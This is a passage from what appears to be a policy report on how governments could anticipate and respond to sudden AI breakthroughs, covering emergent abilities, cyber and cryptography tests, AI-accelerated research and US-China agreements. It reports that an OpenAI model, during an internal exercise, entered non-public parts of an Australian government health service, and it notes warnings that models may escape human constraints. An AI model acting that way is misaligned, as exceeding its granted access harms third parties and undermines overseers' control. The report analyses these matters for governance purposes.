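Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain and couldn't sabotage one elsewhere. A breakthrough anywhere would still affect them, so they have the strongest interest in arrangements that don't depend on predicting where it will happen. But Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers have become much less willing to accept strict rules. They worry about losing access to advanced AI, and Britain and the European Union have both given more priority to growth and competitiveness.

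These countries have some leverage over hardware. According to the MIRI team, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Together, their governments could insist that buyers register every new chip. This pressure would work slowly, though, because the United States and China could keep using the chips they already have, and those are the chips that matter if a breakthrough is only months away.

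Middle powers could also host important AI hardware. The commentary on the MIRI treaty raises the possibility of moving it to third countries, which could seize it if its owner left the agreement. This would give each superpower a guarantee that doesn't rely on the other's good faith, which the superpowers can't easily give each other, but it would also make the host an obvious target in a crisis.

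Some of these countries already have technical knowledge, a more modest asset. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Wilkinson and colleagues want such institutes to have formal emergency powers and matching funding, instead of only advising ministers. They also want countries to prepare treaty texts now, partly so that the superpowers can't shut them out of whatever arrangement follows a disaster.

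### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can break the current deadlock. They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster, such as a frozen financial system, a deadly failure of autonomous weapons or a loss of human control. A shock speeds up decisions and makes it harder for any one government to refuse. They cite the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the international banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They also warn that a crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19.

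In the researchers' case studies, governments did best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. The researchers therefore recommend writing modular agreements in advance, with red lines that governments have already accepted. Officials would also need ways to shut down a model, private contacts in rival governments, and better information from the companies that hold most of the evidence.

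A sudden breakthrough might not leave time for any of this. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost thirty years. If they agreed on an AI treaty as quickly and then needed MIRI's 120 days to register chips, the process would take about nine months. That would be soon enough if self-improving AI took two years to become superintelligent, but too late if it took six months.

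Preparation could save most of that time. With an agreed text and a list of known sites, inspectors could begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, as the MIRI plan envisages. Six months might then be enough. If the change took only days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, even a prepared agreement would probably come too late unless it was already in force.

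The argument is therefore much stronger if a smaller disaster comes before the breakthrough than if the breakthrough is itself the crisis. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl fell on many countries and benefited none of them, whereas a country that suddenly had strong AI might see it as a triumph and have less reason than before to accept limits. Its rivals might respond by racing harder, as the United States did after the Soviet atomic test. The breakthrough might not even be visible, since a company could use a new model internally for months before telling anyone.

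Governments could agree to start emergency measures without waiting for visible harm, for instance when a developer finds that its AI can do most of the company's research without people. This would work only if developers recognised that point when they reached it and told someone outside the company.

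## Whether sudden jumps and their dates can be foreseen (2022–2026)

Emergency measures that start when a developer crosses some threshold are much easier to prepare if someone can predict roughly when that will happen. Scaling laws let developers predict a model's loss before they train it, but researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether anyone can predict what the model will be able to do. They first argued about tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, and by late 2026 about abilities such as breaking into company networks, finding flaws in the mathematics behind internet encryption, and doing AI research.

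### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, test scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, or about 2×10^22 training operations, could hardly add three-digit numbers. On a 57-subject knowledge test, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much training compute did far better.

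GPT-3's failure on a test called Word in Context shows how hard such jumps were to foresee. In the test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it did better than guessing without the change GPT-3's developers had suggested.

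Techniques can be emergent too, helping only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps brought no benefit below roughly 10^23 training operations. Training models to follow instructions made the small ones worse, though another group soon got similar training to work in smaller models of a different design. Better methods or data can therefore lower these thresholds. But a small team that tried step-by-step reasoning on a small model would have had good reason to drop an idea that later became central to the field.

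In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^L. For a task with 50 steps, this gives:

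| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 93% | 46.5 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 97% | 48.5 | 21.8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |

When a task has many steps, raising the accuracy of each step by a tenth can make a model more than a hundred times as likely to finish the task. Small tests exaggerate this jump because they can miss low success rates. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing every task in a 100-task test, so its developers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

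Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models. The models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when only a perfect answer counted. When the researchers counted how many digits were wrong in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The team also found that more than 92% of the abilities Wei's group had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced fake jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

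This explains much of the evidence, but probably not all of it. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of their tasks improved steadily while the scores stayed flat, but that didn't tell them at what size the scores would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exams using the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which is a smooth measure, and still found a turning point once training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives changes in the scoring rule, the choice of questions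 and the wording of the prompt. Many of the early examples would not survive a change in the scoring rule.

For a government, though, the all-or-nothing scoring rule is often the right one, because an attacker who gets only 49 of the 50 necessary steps right has not broken into the network. Governments can still use the smooth measure for early warning, since it can show improvement while the success rate is close to zero.

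The 32-step network attack on which AISI tested Kimi K3 is a good example. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the best American models in six or seven. If all the steps were equally hard, K3 would be about 93% reliable on each step and the American models between 98% and 99%. Someone who knew that K3's reliability was rising by two points every few months could have predicted the change in its success rate quite well. But some steps are much harder than others, and a good model can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The forecaster also has to pick the right task and start measuring before any model can complete it. Schaeffer's team mostly smoothed out jumps that others had already found.

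### A steady index and abrupt tests

The Epoch AI index suggests that general capability has grown steadily. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, in nearly a straight line. Thirteen models set or extended the record between then and June 2026, and all of them were within 2.2 points of the line, or less than two months of progress. (Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, so this demonstrates steadiness but not foresight.)

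However, the line had a sharp bend at the start, which coincided with OpenAI's first reasoning models. One of them beat the previous record by 6.6 points on the day of its release. Models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year. Extending their trend would have predicted a score of around 144 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which the slower trend would not reach until 2029. Simple extrapolation would have worked well for the 21 months after the bend, but it would have failed badly at the one point where the method changed, when a warning would have been most useful.

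Epoch AI's trend also implies a testable prediction, a score of 168.8 (90% interval 165.2 to 175.0) for a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026. The data behind it end in August, before OpenAI released its GPT-6 models. By then Claude Fable 5 had held the record for more than two months, and that record was about 2.5 points below the trend line, so anyone relying on published scores that summer would have seen a slight slowdown.

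Scores on individual tests rose much more abruptly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference came from the software around the model, so a capability can also appear to jump without new training.

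The index can rise steadily while scores on a single test jump. At 14 points a year, the index gains a little over 9 points in eight months. Under the formula that Epoch AI uses to relate capability to test scores, a test would go from 1% to 70% in that time if its steepness were about 0.58, nearly three times the value of 0.2 in the earlier example. A test is that steep when its tasks all become solvable at about the same level of capability. Nobody could have predicted the date of the jump from the index in March, because when every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores give very little information about its difficulty or steepness.

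AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more worrying jump. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated network the institute has built. It has stronger security than the network used to test Kimi K3, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra is on Epoch AI's line, it is only about seven points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, or half a year of ordinary progress.

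AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A well-defended company would be a harder target. But none of these conditions explains the difference between the two generations of models.

AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) described the institute as caught off guard by the speed of progress. This is strong evidence that dates are hard to predict, because AISI's staff designed the network, had tested the earlier models on simpler ones, and get access that most governments don't. A ministry relying only on published scores would probably have made a worse prediction.

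AISI did anticipate further progress. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, and AISI then began building harder networks because it expected models to keep improving. The date when models beat Zero Energy surprised AISI, but those models came from OpenAI, an obvious candidate, so nobody had reason to be surprised by where they were developed.

### Two laboratories find weaknesses in cryptography

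Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of this mathematics "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had told the US government first.

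The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries depend more on having a good enough model than on luck. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of a discovery in a given period if it takes a lucky accident, but an 80% chance if a good enough model is all it needs. Both laboratories would succeed 1% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, so on these made-up numbers two discoveries favour the second explanation by 64 to 1. A breakthrough that depends mainly on having a strong enough model will tend to occur in several places at about the same time, as Hanson expected, and a single project will find it hard to keep the breakthrough to itself.

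The companies have disclosed too little to be sure of this. They may have found different weaknesses, and they are withholding the dates, so the discoveries could be a week or several months apart. The two searches were also not fully independent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but anyone who read about them could see that similar searches with a stronger model were promising. A shared hint like that would explain why both companies looked for weaknesses, but not why both found them.

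The episode is much weaker evidence about whether a breakthrough could come from any country. Both companies are American, hire from the same pool of researchers, buy from many of the same suppliers, and have some of the largest supplies of chips in the world. Their discoveries show that two developers at the frontier can find such weaknesses, but not that a developer outside it could have found them first.

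But other countries could follow fairly soon. If the search mainly needs a strong model, Chinese developers might be able to repeat it after their usual lag of several months. For example, if the discovery were made in October 2026, a lag of three to eight months would put the Chinese equivalent between January and June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The announcement might shorten the lag, because other laboratories now know there is something to find, as DeepSeek did when it built R1.

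The day before the announcement, Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or inside a handful of AI laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. She opposes slowing the research because that would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

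Her argument is sound but limited. A weakness in an algorithm is the same in every country, and keeping quiet about it doesn't stop anyone else from finding it. But building a system that can find it takes a great many chips. Her argument therefore best supports replacing vulnerable systems everywhere without waiting to see who makes the discovery next. It is weaker evidence about which countries could make it, and it doesn't show that limits on very large training runs would be useless.

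People had foreseen this kind of discovery. Besides the July results, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI-powered mathematics might break the public-key encryption that protects messages and web browsing. The warning was right about the type of danger but gave system operators no date to plan around. Even with a precise warning, many would have needed years to replace their software.

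### Forecasts that moved by years

Forecasts of more general milestones have been changing quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, publishes an update every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

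Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be strong AI by almost any definition. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

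The AI Futures Project made this change mainly because of a single report. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It considered both figures very uncertain, and when it included models from all developers, scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast as before.

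Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive. Unlikely events sometimes happen, and one miss doesn't prove that the method is bad. But these specialists follow the field full-time, and the acceleration they missed was already under way when they wrote.

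Their new dates are not very stable either. One version of their main model puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in February 2027, while simpler extrapolations of the recent trend give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

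#### A faster pace and an accelerating one

At twice the old pace, a company makes two years' worth of progress every year. This is fast, but the pace is constant. If the pace itself then doubled every six months, the company would make about 4.3 years' worth of progress in the next year and more than 17 in the year after. Good and Yudkowsky had this second pattern in mind, and it is hard to tell apart from the first in early data.

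Cotra (2026) takes the second pattern seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed one of its own safety thresholds, which is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. An international agreement that depends on such a threshold needs somebody to decide whether it has been crossed, because a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree.

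Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

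The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI improving itself without them. Such help could also be important without speeding up progress overall, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. Or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a government relying on companies' statements about themselves would have had good reason to relax in October and then worry in November.

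#### Whether institutions set the pace

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the timing of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

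The jumps of 2026 fit that description quite well. An attack on a simulated network either works or fails, and a mathematician can check whether a flaw in an algorithm is real. Success at these tasks is not evidence that AI can run a ministry or judge which research programme is worth ten years of work. If strong AI needs that kind of judgement, it could be further away than the test scores suggest.

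Slow institutions add to security risks, though. A hospital may take years to buy new software, test it and train its staff. Such delays protect an economy from sudden disruption, but they also leave old encryption in place after someone has learned to break it. Kapoor and his co-authors would probably agree, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

#### Self-improving AI in China

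Chinese companies are also using AI to do AI research. At a state-backed technology forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said there was already a practical path towards it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In a small example of this, Moonshot used an early Kimi K3 to improve the code that runs the model.

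Luo's remark states an ambition and doesn't show how much faster any Chinese laboratory is working, but it does show that the idea of self-improvement is no secret. If self-improvement depends on an idea, China already has it. If it depends on a model above some level of ability and enough chips to run many copies, the American companies should get there first, and the gap could then widen quickly. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model's weights. In that case the breakthrough would happen where people expected it, and a second country would have it shortly afterwards.

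### How unreleased models hide progress

People outside AI companies see new models only after a delay. AISI had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026, but as Chow notes, the public could not use the model until June. Anthropic must have had it for some time before AISI could test it. During such a delay, a company can use the new model to help build the next one, while public rankings still show an older model at the top.

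The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap a given release delay creates between a company's internal models and what the public has seen. Suppose a company always waits four months before it releases a model. At 14 points a year, its best internal model would be almost 5 points ahead of any public model. At twice that pace, it would be more than 9 points ahead, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Published scores would first show the acceleration four months late. If the company also began to wait longer because its models had become more dangerous, public progress could appear to stall while internal progress was speeding up.

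Even after a model is released, outsiders may not see everything it can do. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra cannot repeat AISI's experiment, because the public version has the safeguards that the institute switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening their safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible, but it would lead a foreign government testing the public models to underestimate what the companies' own researchers can do with them.

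The cryptographic discoveries show how long a company can keep an important result quiet. The two companies made theirs at an unspecified point in "recent months", and the first public sign was a US government announcement on 2 December, three days before their own statement. They had good reasons to wait, since publishing earlier would have helped attackers. But outsiders still don't know when AI first became capable of this, and it will be hard to improve forecasts without knowing when earlier jumps happened.

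METR's investigation tried to solve the problem by giving independent researchers access to Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any confidential information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations had that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it. Better access would therefore reduce the uncertainty about dates but not eliminate it.

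The arrangement gave the world much more information than it would otherwise have had, and led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within a week. But a Chinese official reading the report would have to trust an American organisation's account of evidence that an American company had withheld. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers.

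## What governments agreed and imposed in late 2026

For years, a Chinese official who doubted what an American company disclosed about its models had no regular way to ask the American government about it. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table", with no major agreement. More than two years then passed without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

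Between September and December 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. China also promised new laws, Anthropic postponed a training run, and the United States obtained voluntary commitments from six companies. The United States also tightened its chip controls, the only one of these steps with the force of law.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

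Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's May visit to China that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible. Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

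After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, both governments published what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the two countries also agreed on a channel for incidents and that the next exchange was due by November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports both the dialogue and the channel and puts the next round in November.

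The two governments differ mainly on the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry still calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition.

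It is not clear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

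Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's published summary lists neither. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasised preventing the misuse of AI, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026). These subjects could overlap a good deal in practice, though a government worried about criminals would want different things from the talks than one worried about its own laboratories.

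### What the channel leaves open

Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. By mid-November there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

A recent case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident probably doesn't qualify if the channel covers only threats to national security. It does if the channel covers any model that breaks into a foreign government's computers, but officials may then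 have many such reports to read. Reporting it would also mean that the United States was informing China about a break-in in Australia, which isn't part of the channel.

Bessent wants each country to use the channel to warn the other quickly about serious problems with its own models, according to EconoTimes. This would work much better for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a criminal group in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to shut down an American hospital, the developer, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, would have no record of the attack, and Beijing might learn of it from the American news.

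The channel's largest gap in covering unexpected breakthroughs is that a breakthrough may not involve an incident. A laboratory would count it as a success if its AI started doing nearly all its research. Nothing had gone wrong, either, when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography. Both companies told the US government, but nothing in the published description of the channel would have required Washington to tell Beijing.

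Older agreements are much more specific. Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a government must immediately report any accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The report must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. For an AI breakthrough, advance notice would be more useful than an incident report, because a government could announce a very large training run before it began.

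Speed also depends on how soon companies tell their own governments. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Federal officials would then have to decide whether to use the channel.

#### Whether anyone would believe the message

Neither government has described a way to verify the other's reports or to detect incidents the other fails to report. Swedish monitors detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but an escaped AI model leaves no radioactivity to detect. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that a serious incident happened in a Chinese laboratory this month, and a 50% chance that China would report it if it did. If China reports nothing that month, the chance that an incident happened falls only to about 11%.

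Christopher LaRoche worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel could help prevent this, but a government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would be unlikely to alert its target. So prompt reporting matters for trust as well as for limiting damage.

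When a government reports an incident, it also reveals what its country's model can do, such as break out of a test and enter a foreign network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems realistic, though the most important incidents will often be sensitive.

### Three accounts of one meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentioned no military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed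 superintelligence without going into a definition. This is weak evidence of a joint set of rules, especially as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

Bessent made the most definite claim, describing a deal on military AI to the American broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and in the third, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone could not choose its own target under the first version, but it probably could under the other two if a person had ordered the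 wider operation.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more, but a week after his interview neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Requiring human approval also gives humans little control if an officer has only thirty seconds to accept a machine's recommendation.

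If both armies kept the promise, they would be less likely to start a war by acting automatically on a false alarm. That would be valuable when each side fears the other is close to a breakthrough. The promise would not slow a breakthrough or help anyone notice one.

### Commitments by American companies

On 29 September, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and on 3 December the White House gave them until the end of the year to do so. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are due.

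Good auditors could address one of the problems METR met at Anthropic, where outsiders got access only because the company chose to invite them. If auditors at all the leading companies measured how much AI was speeding up research, the US government could compare the results and might see an acceleration months before it appeared in public test scores. But the commitments are between the companies and the White House, and foreign governments have no right to see what the auditors find. The Accord could therefore give Washington earlier warning of a breakthrough without helping other governments anticipate it.

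### The rule on rented chips

The United States had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while trying to develop its own.

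Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If each release still came out five months behind the American frontier, as Kimi K3 did, the company's best model would be an average of eight months behind with releases every six months, and eleven months behind with releases every twelve. China as a whole would fall back less if other developers released models in the meantime, but they may lose their rented chips too.

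Three extra months would be worth having if the United States used them to repair vulnerable software. A Chinese breakthrough would still be possible, and the rule might make one harder to detect. A data centre operator outside China knows roughly how much computing power each customer rents, and its government can ask for that information. If Chinese developers move their work from these data centres to domestic or smuggled chips, outsiders lose this information.

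Critics of export controls argue that the controls increase hostility and so make cooperation harder. The new restrictions in November did not stop Xi from calling for coordination on AI safety the same week, which is some evidence against the strongest version of that argument. But his call doesn't show that China would accept inspections from a country that was trying to slow it down. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a reason to keep the controls however well the dialogue goes.

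### China's warnings and promised laws

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

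Officials can take an essay in a party journal as permission to discuss its subject, even though the essay is not policy. The essay also matters in the United States, where those who favour racing often assume that Chinese leaders would never hold back because they do not take the danger seriously. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should switch from racing to restraint if its estimate of the chance that its rival is willing to hold back rises from 5% to 15%. A published warning could support such a shift, though it is easy to publish a warning without acting on it, and Chinese developers are pursuing self-improving AI themselves.

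The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The standards could give Beijing early warning of a domestic breakthrough if they apply to models that companies use only internally. As with the American auditors, other countries would depend on what Beijing chose to share.

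Xi has asked for much more than a bilateral channel: at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared international rules and technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reports that China used the conference to form AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. A country that is behind in AI has an interest in rules that bind the country ahead, and in allies who support those rules. This helps explain why Washington distrusts the proposals, though it doesn't make them bad.

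### The United Nations

Only the United Nations offers nearly every country a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

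Neither body has any power over laboratories. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do in its reports, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which excludes some of the projects other countries would most want to know about. The panel could still help governments that have no AI experts of their own. But it reports only once a year, so it might not describe a breakthrough until eleven months after it happened.

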